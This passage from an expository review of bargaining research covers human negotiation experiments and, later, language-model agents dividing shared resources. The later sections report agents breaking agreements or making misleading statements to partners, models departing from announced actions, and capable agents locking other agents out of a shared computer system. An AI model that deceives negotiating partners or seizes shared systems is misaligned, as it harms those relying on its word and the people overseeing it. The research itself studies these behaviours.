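Backus and colleagues treated the change as a natural experiment, an outside event that creates groups researchers can compare much as they would in a laboratory. They studied 3.3 million negotiations from four weeks before the change to four weeks after it. To separate the effect of messages from that of a holiday or a general trend on the site, they measured how much the success rate changed for desktop buyers and subtracted the change for mobile buyers.

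By this measure, the option to send messages raised the success rate by about 0.4 percentage points. The effect is small because only 5% to 6% of desktop negotiations after the change contained a message. If the whole improvement came from those negotiations, messages made them 7.7 percentage points more likely to end in a sale. About 56% of all negotiations failed, so this is equivalent to a 14% fall in breakdowns. The reported standard error implies a range of roughly 3 to 12 percentage points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

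Comparing negotiations with and without messages would have given the wrong estimate of the messages' effect, because people wrote more often when negotiating over expensive items, which are harder to sell through bargaining. Only 31% of buyers' messages and 23% of sellers' messages ended in a sale, compared with 44% of all negotiations.

The comparison with mobile buyers assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend if eBay had changed nothing. Backus and colleagues found no sign that the trends differed in the six weeks before the change. The success rate for mobile buyers barely moved afterwards.

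### Learning what to write

People started using messages within days, but the effect on sales took about four weeks to reach full size. To find out why, Backus and colleagues compared the two-word phrases in messages from week to week. Sellers' messages became steadily more like those of the tenth week, and the changes slowed over time. The pattern was strongest among sellers who wrote often. Buyers' messages showed no clear trend. Only 496 buyers sent five or more messages, compared with 3,351 sellers, so few buyers had much chance to learn.

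Experienced sellers tended to write about costs that buyers might overlook, such as eBay's commission, and their messages were polite, restrained and precise. Less experienced sellers were more effusive and praised the product more often. Explaining that eBay takes a share of the price gives the buyer a reason to believe that the seller can't go much lower.

Messages that resembled those of the tenth week were also more likely to end in a sale. Complete resemblance was associated with a probability of a sale 6.6 percentage points higher than no resemblance. When Backus and colleagues compared messages by the same seller, the estimate fell to 4.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Learning is a plausible explanation for the delay, but better sellers may have written in this style from the start.

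### From eBay to simultaneous demands

The eBay study follows people for weeks as they spend their own money on items with an average asking price of about $100. Laboratory participants usually bargain for small sums in a single session. A session of an hour or two might have missed an effect that took a month to develop.

But the eBay data didn't include how much each side valued the item. Some negotiations failed because the buyer valued the item less than the seller did, and no message should have changed that. Some buyers and sellers may also have used messages to arrange a sale outside eBay, which would count as a failure in the data. Both problems could make the benefit of messages look smaller than it was. The estimate also applies only to negotiations where someone chose to write, so it may not hold for people who had nothing to say.

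It is also unclear what the messages changed. "Shipping" was among the most common words on both sides, so some messages probably settled practical details. Others may have changed what people believed about each other's limits or made them more willing to compromise.

We can't infer from this how often messages prevent incompatible demands, because people on eBay bargain by making offers. About half of the negotiations went to at least a second round, so an exaggerated claim didn't necessarily end the bargaining.

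## Human evidence that talk can harden positions

In most of the experiments so far, people could change their minds freely, and the worst they could do to each other was refuse a deal. Bargainers outside the laboratory may also bind themselves to a demand, threaten the other side, answer to people who are watching, or open with a number the other side finds insulting. Any of these could turn a conversation into a stand-off, but they don't all do so in experiments.

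### Commitments that always bind

Schelling warned that two people who commit at the same moment can easily end up with nothing, because neither knows what the other will do. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested binding commitments with 288 students in Jena. In each of 16 rounds, every student faced a new opponent, and each pair had 12 euros to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so a deal added 10 euros to their combined payoff.

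A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the proposer offered a split and the responder, without seeing it, named the smallest share they would accept. Another third played a version in which the responder announced a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. In the last version, both players announced binding minimums at the same time, saw each other's, and then played the ultimatum game within those limits. If the two minimums added up to more than 12, there was no deal.

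A selfish responder who can commit should demand 10, which leaves the proposer with the same 2 euros they would get from an impasse. In theory this holds even when both can commit, because the proposer has no reason to commit. The proposer can wait to see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that, which avoids the risk of a clash. By this reasoning, pairs should reach a deal in all three versions, but Schelling's warning applies if proposers commit anyway.

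Proposers did commit, but the clashes mostly disappeared with practice. Responders' commitments averaged 6.4 euros, the most common choice was half, and nobody committed to 10. When both sides could commit, nearly all players ended up asking for 5 or 6. In late rounds, the students collected almost 100% of the available money in both commitment games. Compared with the ultimatum game, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit and 26 points more likely when both could.

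With commitment, responders earned over 2 euros more by the last round than in the ultimatum game, while proposers earned about the same. The responders' gain came from money that pairs in the ultimatum game lost when responders rejected low offers.

Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that people respond to how much freedom the other side leaves them. A responder who commits to only half still leaves the proposer a good outcome, and the proposer reciprocates. They argue that a simple dislike of inequality can't explain why proposers in the ultimatum game asked for more than responders did in the commitment games, since the two roles have nearly mirror-image incentives.

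That comparison depends on whether we count all 12 euros or only the 10 that a deal added. Proposers in the ultimatum game offered 40% of the 12 euros on average, so they kept about 7.2. They would have had 2 without a deal, so they took about 5.2 of the 10 euros it added. Responders with a commitment asked for more than 6 of those 10 euros. Both sides may simply have treated 6–6 as the fair split and paid little attention to the proposer's fallback.

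The design also made agreement easier than in a Nash demand game. If both players asked for only 4 euros, the proposer still allocated the remaining 4, so the pair lost no money by being cautious. The students also had 16 rounds to learn what others would do, and agreement in the commitment games rose by one or two percentage points per round. Two strangers who commit once, without that experience, could still clash. Because every commitment was certain to hold, the experiment didn't test Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction that commitments with some chance of failing lead both sides to demand everything.

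### Partial commitments and stubbornness

People often choose how firmly to commit. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders in a modified ultimatum game set both a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. The commitment is fully credible only if the penalty is at least as large as the minimum, because with a smaller penalty the responder can still gain by accepting some offers below the minimum.

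Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give in to those who did. The others may have wanted a way out in case the proposer also had a high minimum. To test this, Chen and colleagues told some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept. The results suggested that responders had not chosen weak commitments for this reason. Chlaß and Miettinen interpret the experiment as showing that the risk of impasse didn't affect how people bargained.

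A player can also gain from looking committed even when nothing binds them. Chlaß and Miettinen cite an experiment by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) in which players announced demands and, if these were incompatible, each waited for the other to concede. The underlying theory is that ordinary players can benefit from acting stubborn if there is even a small chance of meeting someone who truly is.

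For example, suppose both players have demanded 60. Player 1 can concede now and take 40, or wait a little longer. If player 2 gives in first, player 1 gets 60. If not, player 1 concedes and gets 35, because the delay reduces the payoff by 5. Waiting is worthwhile if player 2 is more than 20% likely to give in. But the longer player 2 holds out, the more likely player 2 is never to give in, and eventually player 1 should stop waiting. The clash in this game delays agreement, and how much the players lose depends on how long each pretends they will never give in.

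### The option to make a final offer

People usually make commitments in the middle of a conversation. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, gave pairs a salary budget to divide after a general knowledge quiz. They told participants that the company had previously given 75% to the better performer, so the better scorer could argue for 75–25 and the other for 50–50. Some pairs had ten minutes to exchange messages and offers. Others had the same ten minutes, but the better scorer could at any point make a final offer that the other had to accept or reject. In the remaining pairs, the better scorer made a single final offer and the two could not talk.

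| | Chat | Chat with a final-offer option | Final offer without chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scorer's average share of agreed deals | 55% | 60% | 64% |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 28 |

Only three of the 29 better scorers who could make a final offer during a chat did so. Those with this option also opened no more aggressively than those without it, asking for about 73% of the budget compared with 72%. The difference came from the lower scorers, who responded to opening offers by conceding 54% to opponents who could make a final offer and 45% to those who couldn't.

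So the power to commit changed how the money was split without a visible increase in failures. The sample is too small to rule out an increase, since a true failure rate of 5% would still produce no failures in 29 pairs 23% of the time. Only one side could commit, and most participants on both sides considered this fair. Pairs in which both people could end the conversation with an ultimatum might have failed more often.

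The first offers also show how much the rules matter. In the pairs with ordinary chat that eventually agreed, better scorers first asked for 68% on average and lower scorers for 55%, a total of 123%. In a Nash demand game, demands like these would have left both with nothing. Here they had time to lower their demands, and 28 of the 29 pairs with ordinary chat reached a deal.

Commitment may be more dangerous when people don't know each other's costs. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested a model by Konrad and Thum in which one side's commitment before negotiations makes agreement less likely. The parties negotiated over a public good, and each knew only its own cost of contributing. The drop in agreement was no longer statistically significant once Hoffmann and colleagues allowed for behaviour that did not maximise people's own earnings, but it became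 significant again when participants could communicate.

In that setting, talk did not remove the problem that commitment caused and made it easier to detect, because talk changed some kinds of non-selfish behaviour more than others. The result may not carry over to a demand game, since a public good is not a fixed sum to be divided. But the experiment is a rare one that combined talk, commitment and private information, and the combination did not help.

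### Gates and threats

The best-known evidence that talk can fail comes from a game about two trucking companies. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published their first experiment with it in 1960. As PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) describes it, one player runs Acme and the other runs Bolt, and each earns more the faster their truck delivers its goods. The quickest route for both includes a one-lane stretch of road, which the trucks approach from opposite ends. Each player also has a longer road to themselves, but it is so slow that using it loses money. A pair does best by taking turns to go first on the one-lane stretch.

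Some players also controlled a gate that could block the other's truck. According to the summary in *The Face of Bargaining*, pairs in which both players had a gate found it hardest to agree, pairs with one gate had somewhat less trouble, and only pairs without gates were able to maximise their earnings.

Deutsch and Krauss (1962), in *Studies of interpersonal bargaining*, then let players talk over headphones. Having the option to talk made no difference to how well pairs did. When the experimenters required players to talk, pairs with one gate did better, but pairs with two gates did not.

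Pairs with two gates did no better when they had to talk, so optional talk can't have failed only because angry players stopped speaking. *The Face of Bargaining* points to players' need to save face. Suppose Bolt has just closed a gate on Acme. If Acme offers to let Bolt go first, Acme may seem to be giving in to force, even though both would earn more by taking turns. When both players have gates, both can end up in this position.

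We should interpret this result cautiously. Talk neither helped nor hurt pairs with two gates by a detectable amount, but that doesn't prove it had no effect. The damage came from the gates, which players could use to hurt each other repeatedly over many trips. A one-shot demand game has nothing similar, since a player can punish a greedy opponent only by making an incompatible demand, which also ends the game.

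Threats made only in words can work differently. In the experiment reported in *The bargaining power of commitment*, players could announce their actions before a sequential hawk–dove game, where each player can be aggressive or hold back, and both do badly if both are aggressive. Participants did not realise at first that a threat could help them, but with experience senders learned to use threats to increase their own payoffs. Many participants lied about what they would do, which reduced their bargaining power.

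A threat therefore shifted money towards the person making it when the listener believed it and gave way. In the trucking game, nobody doubted that a gate could close, but players may have been unwilling to give way to someone who had closed one because it meant losing face.

### Negotiating in front of an audience

Dutta's example of political leaders suggests that an audience can turn a statement into a commitment, because voters punish leaders who back down. Laboratory studies since the 1970s have generally found that representatives bargain more competitively than people who negotiate for themselves, especially when the people they represent want them to be tough.

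*Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports an experiment that measured impasse directly. Negotiators played a game with the payoffs of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. Some were accountable to constituents and others bargained only for themselves, and some in each group were under high time pressure.

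Time pressure made people who were bargaining for themselves less competitive and more likely to reach agreement. It did not have the same effect on people who had to answer to constituents. Deadlines often make stubborn sides compromise. If an audience weakens that effect, demands that would have been harmless in a private negotiation could still be incompatible when time runs out.

The experiment varied whether negotiators were accountable, not whether they had made a public demand. A representative might hold out because backing down from a stated number is embarrassing, or because they believe their constituents want a tough negotiator regardless of what was said. Talk is the cause only in the first case. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could let constituents see the final result in every case but hear the opening demand only in some. An audience could also encourage agreement,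 if constituents would be angrier about an impasse than about a modest deal.

### When an opening number moves the split

A non-binding opening offer can change the outcome of a negotiation even without an audience. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues combined 374 estimates from 90 studies with more than 16,000 participants. They measured effects in standard deviations to compare studies with different stakes.

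Making an ambitious first offer rather than a moderate one raised the value a negotiator got from a deal by 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect. According to IMD's *The start of the deal*, a summary for managers, ambitious offers lead to better outcomes about 75% of the time. The effect was largest when people negotiated over a single issue such as price, which is the case closest to dividing a fixed sum.

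The true effect is probably smaller. Studies that find a clear result are easier to publish, and Petrowsky and colleagues found signs of this bias in the research on agreement value. One correction for it roughly halved the effect of ambitious offers, to 0.56, with an uncertainty range that just included zero. The advantage of simply going first was even less certain, falling from 0.42 to 0.10 under the same correction and to about zero under another.

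The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* reports an objection by Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School that some studies left out negotiations that ended in impasse. If aggressive offers produce a few excellent deals and many failures, a study that averages only the completed deals will make those offers look far better than they are.

### When an opening number ends the talks

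When Petrowsky and colleagues analyzed impasses separately, ambitious offers reduced the chance of a deal by 0.42 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.11 to 0.73. They found few signs of publication bias in this analysis. But the estimate comes from 13 effects in only seven studies, and they note that their statistical method is reliable for averages with about ten or more studies. All seven studies involved a single issue on which the two sides had opposite interests.

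By a standard conversion of the effect, if 20% of negotiations fail after a moderate opening offer, roughly 35% would fail after an ambitious one, with a range of 23% to 48%. Suppose a moderate offer leads to an equal split of 100 whenever there is a deal. The person making it then earns 0.80 × 50 = 40 on average. At a 35% failure rate, someone making an ambitious offer must get almost 62 per deal to do as well. The pair's average total drops from 80 to 65 however they split the money.

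In two experiments, Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012, *Starting high and ending with nothing*) found that extreme first offers offended people and caused them to walk away. Negotiators with little power and those with a lot were equally offended, but only the less powerful left. This is surprising if we assume that weak bargainers have to put up with more. It also means that offence alone doesn't determine whether talks break down.

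Petrowsky and colleagues asked why the same offer can both improve a deal and prevent one. They ran two further experiments with 2,121 people, who played buyers and received a first offer from a scripted seller. In one, the buyers could pay up to $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher opening offers led to higher counteroffers, mainly by making buyers think of the plant's good points. They also made buyers expect an impasse, mainly by making them angry.

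This suggests that an anchor moves the split by one process and causes impasse by another. If so, a bargainer might get the first effect without the second, for instance by explaining a high number politely. But the evidence for these processes comes from ratings buyers gave after making their counteroffers, so it can't prove that anger caused anything.

The main measure of impasse was also the buyers' own prediction, not a breakdown between two real people. The scripted seller rejected every counteroffer below the original price, and three of the four opening prices were above the buyers' limit, so some buyers may have predicted an impasse because they correctly saw that they couldn't afford the plant. The experiments by Schweinsberg and colleagues are better evidence on this point because people did walk away.

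In *Winning a battle but losing the war*, buyers who used an anchoring tactic made higher profits in a single negotiation, but their counterparts were less willing to negotiate with them again. In a second study, where people could make several deals in a market, the same tactic lowered total profits because it led to more impasses and longer negotiations.

### What raises impasse and what only shifts shares

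The clearest evidence of harm is for extreme opening offers and for threats that both sides can carry out. When people know the stakes, commitment has mostly changed how they share the money, and in the Jena experiment it even reduced impasse. Audiences seem to make compromise harder under time pressure, but nobody has shown that the public statement itself causes this.

None of these studies directly shows how a high opening number affects simultaneous demands. In ordinary bargaining, an anchor can help the person who sets it even if it moves the other person only part of the way. Suppose player 1 announces 60, and this pulls player 2's planned demand down from 50 to 44. If they were exchanging offers, player 2 would counter with 44 and they could settle somewhere near 58–42. In a Nash demand game, player 1 demands 60, player 2 demands 44, and both get nothing because the demands total 104,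 more than the 100 available. The announcement helps player 1 only if it brings player 2's demand all the way down to 40.

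## Language-model agents claiming shared resources with and without talk

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also play demand games. Two models can write to each other in ordinary sentences before submitting their claims, and researchers can read the private notes each made before choosing. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a Nash demand game with free conversation.

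### A shared pool and private projects

In each round, two agents share 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has a limited budget and three projects, which turn particular mixes of resources into points. Neither knows the other's projects at the start. Each agent can send up to five messages and then submits a claim without seeing the other's. If the claims for any resource exceed the supply, both agents score zero for that round. A game lasts four rounds, and after each one the agents see each other's claims.

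The messages are cheap talk, since an agent can claim anything it can afford, regardless of what it has said. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own reward. They included a sample reply in which an agent privately thinks "I should bluff", which may have encouraged some agents to hide their plans.

Yao and colleagues measured conflict with a compatibility ratio, M/C. M is the highest total the pair can earn together, and C is the sum of what each could earn with the whole pool to itself.

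In one scenario, the wood agent's best project uses 5 wood and 1 stone, and the stone agent's uses 5 stone and 1 wood. Each project is worth 9 points. Alone, either agent could run its best project twice and score 18, so C is 36. But running both projects twice would take 12 wood and 12 stone, more than the pool holds. The most the agents can score together is 19, so the ratio is 19/36, or about 0.53.

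The scenarios had ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At a ratio of 1, both agents can get everything they want. At 0.5, the pair can earn only about as much together as either could alone, so they are nearly dividing a fixed sum.

The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each played against itself and both others, making six pairings. In half the games both agents remembered earlier rounds, and in the other half one agent's memory was wiped after each round. The projects either stayed the same or changed every round. Combined with three degrees of conflict, these settings give 12 conditions. Each pairing played ten games in each condition, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

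Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that every model had solved alone, on a single attempt, when shown both agents' projects. The models could therefore solve these scenarios, although a model that solved a scenario once might not solve it every time.

### How much talk helped

To measure the effect of talk, Yao and colleagues also ran games in which the agents made their claims without talking first. The table compares these with the games in which two copies of the same model could talk.

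| | Strong conflict (0.5) | Mild conflict (0.8) | Compatible goals (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds without a clash, no talk | 21.8% | 33.0% | 61.5% |
| Rounds without a clash, talk | 69.5% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Efficiency, no talk | 18.0% | 29.0% | 56.8% |
| Efficiency, talk | 63.2% | 75.3% | 87.2% |
| Rounds with the best joint total, no talk | 7.5% | 18.8% | 39.7% |
| Rounds with the best joint total, talk | 33.0% | 54.7% | 70.2% |

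Talk added about 48 percentage points to the share of rounds without a clash under both strong and mild conflict, and about 30 points when goals were compatible. But it prevented a smaller proportion of the clashes that happened in silence when conflict was strong (61%) than when it was mild (72%) or absent (77%). The 61% is close to the reduction from one minute of messages among the students in Japan.

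Silent agents probably clashed so often because each claimed what its own best projects needed. In the wood and stone scenario, those claims together never fit within the supply. Silent pairs clashed in 38.5% of rounds even when their goals were compatible, because an agent can often reach its highest score in several ways, and some combinations of the two agents' choices exceed the supply.

Most of the extra reward came from avoiding clashes. Among pairs that didn't clash under strong conflict, silent pairs earned about 83% of the best joint total and talking pairs earned about 91%. If talk had reduced clashes and changed nothing else, efficiency would still have risen from 18% to about 57%.

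Each combination of model, memory condition and degree of conflict had only 32 silent rounds (eight games), compared with 80 rounds with talk. But the effect is too large to be an accident of sampling. Even if we count each four-round game as a single observation, the gain under strong conflict has a margin of error of about ±14 points.

In the silent games, each model also played only with copies of itself. Two copies may reason alike and go for the same resource, so silence might harm a pair of different models less.

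### Copies and mixed pairs

With talk, pairs of different models did clash less often than pairs of copies.

| Pair | Clashes, strong conflict | Clashes, compatible goals | Efficiency, strong conflict | Best joint total, strong conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 22.7% | 3.8% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% | 6.3% | 63.7% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 38.8% | 16.3% | 56.8% | 32.5% |
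| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 1.3% | 79.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 6.3% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 7.5% | 63.8% | 21.9% |

Under strong conflict, two of the three mixed pairs were clearly more efficient than either model was in self-play. The third, Qwen with Sonnet, only equalled Sonnet's self-play result. On average, mixed pairs reached the best joint total slightly less often, so their advantage came from clashing less rather than from finding better divisions.

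A weak partner reduced efficiency more when there was less conflict. Under mild conflict, GPT-5 mini was 85.6% efficient when paired with itself but 77.4% efficient when paired with Qwen.

Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict. This would fit the 40/60 game, where identical players have no basis for deciding who should take the larger share. But nobody tested pairs of different models without talk. Such pairs might make incompatible demands less often than identical pairs even without talk, which would leave fewer clashes for talk to prevent.

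### A failed agreement over wood

Across all 720 games, 15.7% of rounds still ended in a clash. Yao and colleagues reproduce parts of two such rounds, including the agents' private notes. One of these rounds used the wood and stone projects described above, with GPT-5 mini as the stone agent.

The stone agent had proposed that they take 5 stone each. The wood agent worked out that it would waste 4 of its 5 stone and made a better offer, to take 8 wood and 2 stone and leave 2 wood and 8 stone for its partner. The stone agent checked that these amounts added up to the supply, accepted in writing and submitted exactly that claim.

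The program then told the wood agent that its partner had submitted a claim and asked it to submit one too. The wood agent restarted the calculation in its notes, saw that 10 wood and 2 stone would let it run its best project twice for 18 points, and claimed those amounts. The two claims came to 12 wood, and both agents scored zero. If the wood agent had kept to its offer, each agent would have scored 9, and their total would have been one point below the best possible.

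Yao and colleagues call this proposer amnesia, because the notes don't mention the agreement. That seems slightly too strong, since the wood agent assumed its partner had taken about 5 to 8 stone "as discussed", so it remembered something about the stone. It apparently forgot the 2 wood it had offered in the same sentence.

Selfishness doesn't explain the mistake either. The stone agent had said it would take 2 wood, so a claim for all 10 could succeed only if the stone agent didn't claim that wood. The agreement was self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense, so the wood agent had nothing to gain by breaking it.

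In the other example, a Qwen agent proposed taking 6 stone, and Sonnet agreed to take the remaining 4. After Sonnet had submitted its claim, Qwen announced that it would take all 10 and suggested that Sonnet use "the remaining stone", although none was left. In both examples, the agent that claimed too much chose second, when its partner could no longer reply or change its own claim. If the rules had let agents revise their claims after a final message, Sonnet could at least have responded to Qwen's announcement.

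### How often agents broke their word

To look for patterns across all the games, Yao and colleagues had other language models read the transcripts and label what happened in each round. The label "agreement abandonment" appeared in 41.7% of rounds that ended in a clash, but only 7.4% of rounds that reached the best joint total.

The label also covers one-sided statements of intent, such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone", if the agent then claimed something quite different, so the 41.7% is not the share of agreements that agents broke. In one example from Yao and colleagues, the partner had not agreed to anything, and the agent said it was leaning towards one resource and then claimed 9 units of another.

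Many broken statements did not lead to a clash in the same round. The published counts imply that 38% of rounds labelled as containing a broken statement ended in a clash, compared with 11% of the rest. These figures may overstate the link, because the labelling model had access to each round's outcome and may have been more likely to label a statement as broken after a clash. On 40 rounds that people also labelled, agreement between the model and people on this label was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

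Agents may break their word because they lose track of it or because they hope to gain. Yao and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that agents fail to connect the quantities agreed in conversation with the claims they later submit, but they acknowledge that they haven't distinguished this from rational defection. An agent told to maximise its own reward can have a good reason to mislead its partner. If it says it will take stone and the partner therefore leaves all the wood, the agent can profit by taking wood.

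The transcripts probably contain both. In one of the labelled examples, an agent accused its partner in its private notes of lying in the previous round, concluded "I can't trust them", and then made a misleading statement of its own. Agents in other games also break their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models departed from announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios on average, although the researchers had assigned those announcements.

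The labelling model found threats or ultimatums in only 2.4% of all rounds and 4.2% of rounds that ended in a clash.

### First proposals and safe choices

Pairs earned the highest possible joint total in about half of all rounds. In roughly another third, their claims were compatible but they earned less than they could have.

In about two thirds of these disappointing rounds, the labelling models marked an agent as having retreated to a less valuable claim because asking for more seemed risky. In one case, two agents each sought 6 of the 10 stone, and one said that 6 would let it earn 18 points. They settled on 5 each without working out which division would pay more in total. This resembles under-demanding, but here the agents may claim the whole supply of a resource and still waste part of it.

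Equal splits explain only a small part of the loss. Both agents claimed the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds (6.1% of all rounds) had poor outcomes. Sonnet chose equal splits most often and GPT-5 mini least often.

Agents also followed early proposals before they had enough information to judge them. In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other what to take, usually in the first message. In the first round of games with fixed projects, the other agent followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly. Across the experiment, Sonnet followed 44% of proposals, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%.

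The evidence is mixed on whether deferring to the first proposal is harmful, as Yao and colleagues believe. In those first rounds, about 60% of the proposals that agents followed produced the best joint total, a higher share than the average across all rounds. In games where the projects changed every round, the figure was about 41%. Following a first proposal may be a quick way to coordinate, though it works less well when conditions keep changing.

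Nor does this clearly show anchoring, because the agents chose their own first proposals, as people did in Gantner and colleagues' chats.

Yao and colleagues use "stubborn anchoring" to mean repeating the whole division from the previous round. Pairs repeated claims that had clashed only 0.6% of the time, but they repeated compatible claims that had fallen short of the best total 29.2% of the time. This second rate was 40.7% when both agents remembered earlier rounds and 15.9% when one agent's memory was wiped.

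Shared memory helped GPT-5 mini and Qwen reach the best joint total more often overall. But when goals were compatible, Qwen pairs reached it in 38% of rounds with shared memory, compared with 50% without it, apparently because they kept returning to an early, mediocre division.

Repeating a mediocre division can be sensible. Suppose a pair earns 80 out of a possible 100 and has one round left. If they renegotiate with a one-in-four chance of clashing, about the average rate under strong conflict, they can expect at most 75.

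Reaching the best joint total may also not be in each agent's interest. In the wood and stone scenario, running each agent's best project once gives 9–9. The divisions that reach 19 points are unequal, such as 12–7 in favour of the wood agent or 18–1 in favour of the stone agent. An agent trying to maximise only its own score has no reason to give up 9 points for 7, yet the experiment counts 9–9 as a failure to reach the optimum.

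Taking turns could solve this. If the wood agent came out ahead 12–7 in three rounds and the stone agent came out ahead 18–1 in one, they would total 37 and 39 points, compared with 36 each from four rounds of 9–9. But the gain is small, and each agent would have to trust the other to keep to the plan. In games with fixed projects, only 2.2% of pairs alternated who earned more throughout all four rounds.

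### When both agents see everything

Talk lets agents share facts about their projects as well as say what they plan to claim. To find out how many failures came from not knowing those facts, Yao and colleagues ran 120 games in which Qwen and GPT-5 mini could see each other's projects before they talked.

| | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in a clash | 12.3% | 8.1% |
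| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint total | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal splits with poor outcomes | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor divisions that pairs repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds labelled as agreement abandonment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Full disclosure, which let agents see both sets of projects, removed about a third of the clashes. It also removed most of the wasteful equal splits, because agents could recognize them in advance. But most clashes remained, and agents broke their word about as often as before, so missing information can't be the only cause.

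The rise in repetition is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues argue that agents with full information settle on a plan early and then stop negotiating. That is plausible, but the pairs may also have chosen some of these divisions deliberately. Two agents that agree on 9–9 with full information have little reason to reconsider it in the next round.

The test also covered only one pair of models. Yao and colleagues describe it as the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, although Qwen with Sonnet did worse in their results.

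A smaller test with Qwen and Sonnet suggests that the content of the conversation matters. In 20 games with strong conflict, Yao and colleagues told the agents to begin each round by describing their projects and asking about their partner's. Clashes fell from 28.7% to 17.5% of rounds, and the share of rounds with the best joint total rose from 20.7% to 28.8%. When they instead asked agents to think about the other side's goals, the share with the best joint total fell to 16.3%. With so few games, that fall could be chance, but the instruction didn't produce the same benefit.

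None of these tests separates the effect of sharing facts from the effect of announcing intentions. That would require another condition in which agents can see each other's projects but can't talk. These agents could calculate which divisions fit but would still have to guess which one their partner had in mind. Comparing them with talking pairs who can also see each other's projects would show how much talk helps when both sides already know the stakes. Without that comparison, we can't say how much of the 48-point gain would appear in an ordinary Nash demand game, where there are no projects to explain.

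### Repeated rounds and stronger models

The published results combine all four rounds of each game, so they also don't show how much talk helps two agents that meet only once. Agents saw each other's claims after every round, and after 83.3% of clashes, the pair scored points in the next round. In the stable games, pairs that found the best joint total did so in 1.6 rounds on average. Talk might help more in a single round, because agents have no past claims to guide them, or less, because they can't use a failed conversation to improve the next one.

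The three models are also much less capable than the strongest ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single capability score. The three models score between 144 and 147, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. Since late 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

Stronger models may make fewer of the mistakes in these transcripts. In group discussions reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the most capable model was far better than the others at combining facts that different agents held privately. But when Anthropic gave agents incompatible goals on a shared computer system, its most capable models often locked the others out before reaching a truce. Better memory and arithmetic should prevent errors like the wood agent's, but a more capable agent may also be better at spotting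 when it would gain by breaking an agreement.

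## Other language-model experiments that switch messages on and off

The agents in Yao and colleagues' experiment had projects to explain as well as a pool to divide, whereas each player in a plain Nash demand game only names a number. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play that game and 37 others. Each pair had 100 tokens to divide in each of ten rounds. The models could see every earlier round but couldn't talk.

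### Low demands without talk

Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of the 100 tokens on average. Two players with demands in that range leave 18 to 36 tokens unclaimed. OpenAI's newest models demanded more than Anthropic's. When different models played each other, average demands mostly fell between 32% and 51%. By comparison, 36 of the 40 people in Schelling's informal sample asked for exactly half.

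These averages don't show how often demands clashed. In the mixed equilibrium of the 40/60 game, the average demand is only 47, yet 11% of pairs clash. Nine of the strongest models, including four of Anthropic's six, played only against fixed strategies and only once against each, so their low demands may partly be a reaction to opponents that wouldn't adjust.

The models were just as cautious in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Twenty of the 25 models went straight in less than about 9% of rounds. Both players swerving resembles under-demanding, because neither gets the prize for going straight.

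In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, by contrast, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that a model's willingness to cooperate is a poor predictor of how much it will demand. However, Anthropic's models cooperated more than OpenAI's newest ones and also demanded less, which is some evidence against that conclusion.

### Messages in a game about who yields

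Several experiments add messages to simpler games with only two actions. The one closest to a clash over shares is Snowdrift, named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each of whom would rather the other did the shovelling. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used these payoffs:

| | Other player yields | Other player refuses |
|---|---|---|
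| You yield | 3 | 1 |
| You refuse | 5 | 0 |

As in the 40/60 game, each player does best by refusing while the other yields, and both do worst if both refuse. The main difference is that a player who yields gets less if the other refuses than if the other also yields.

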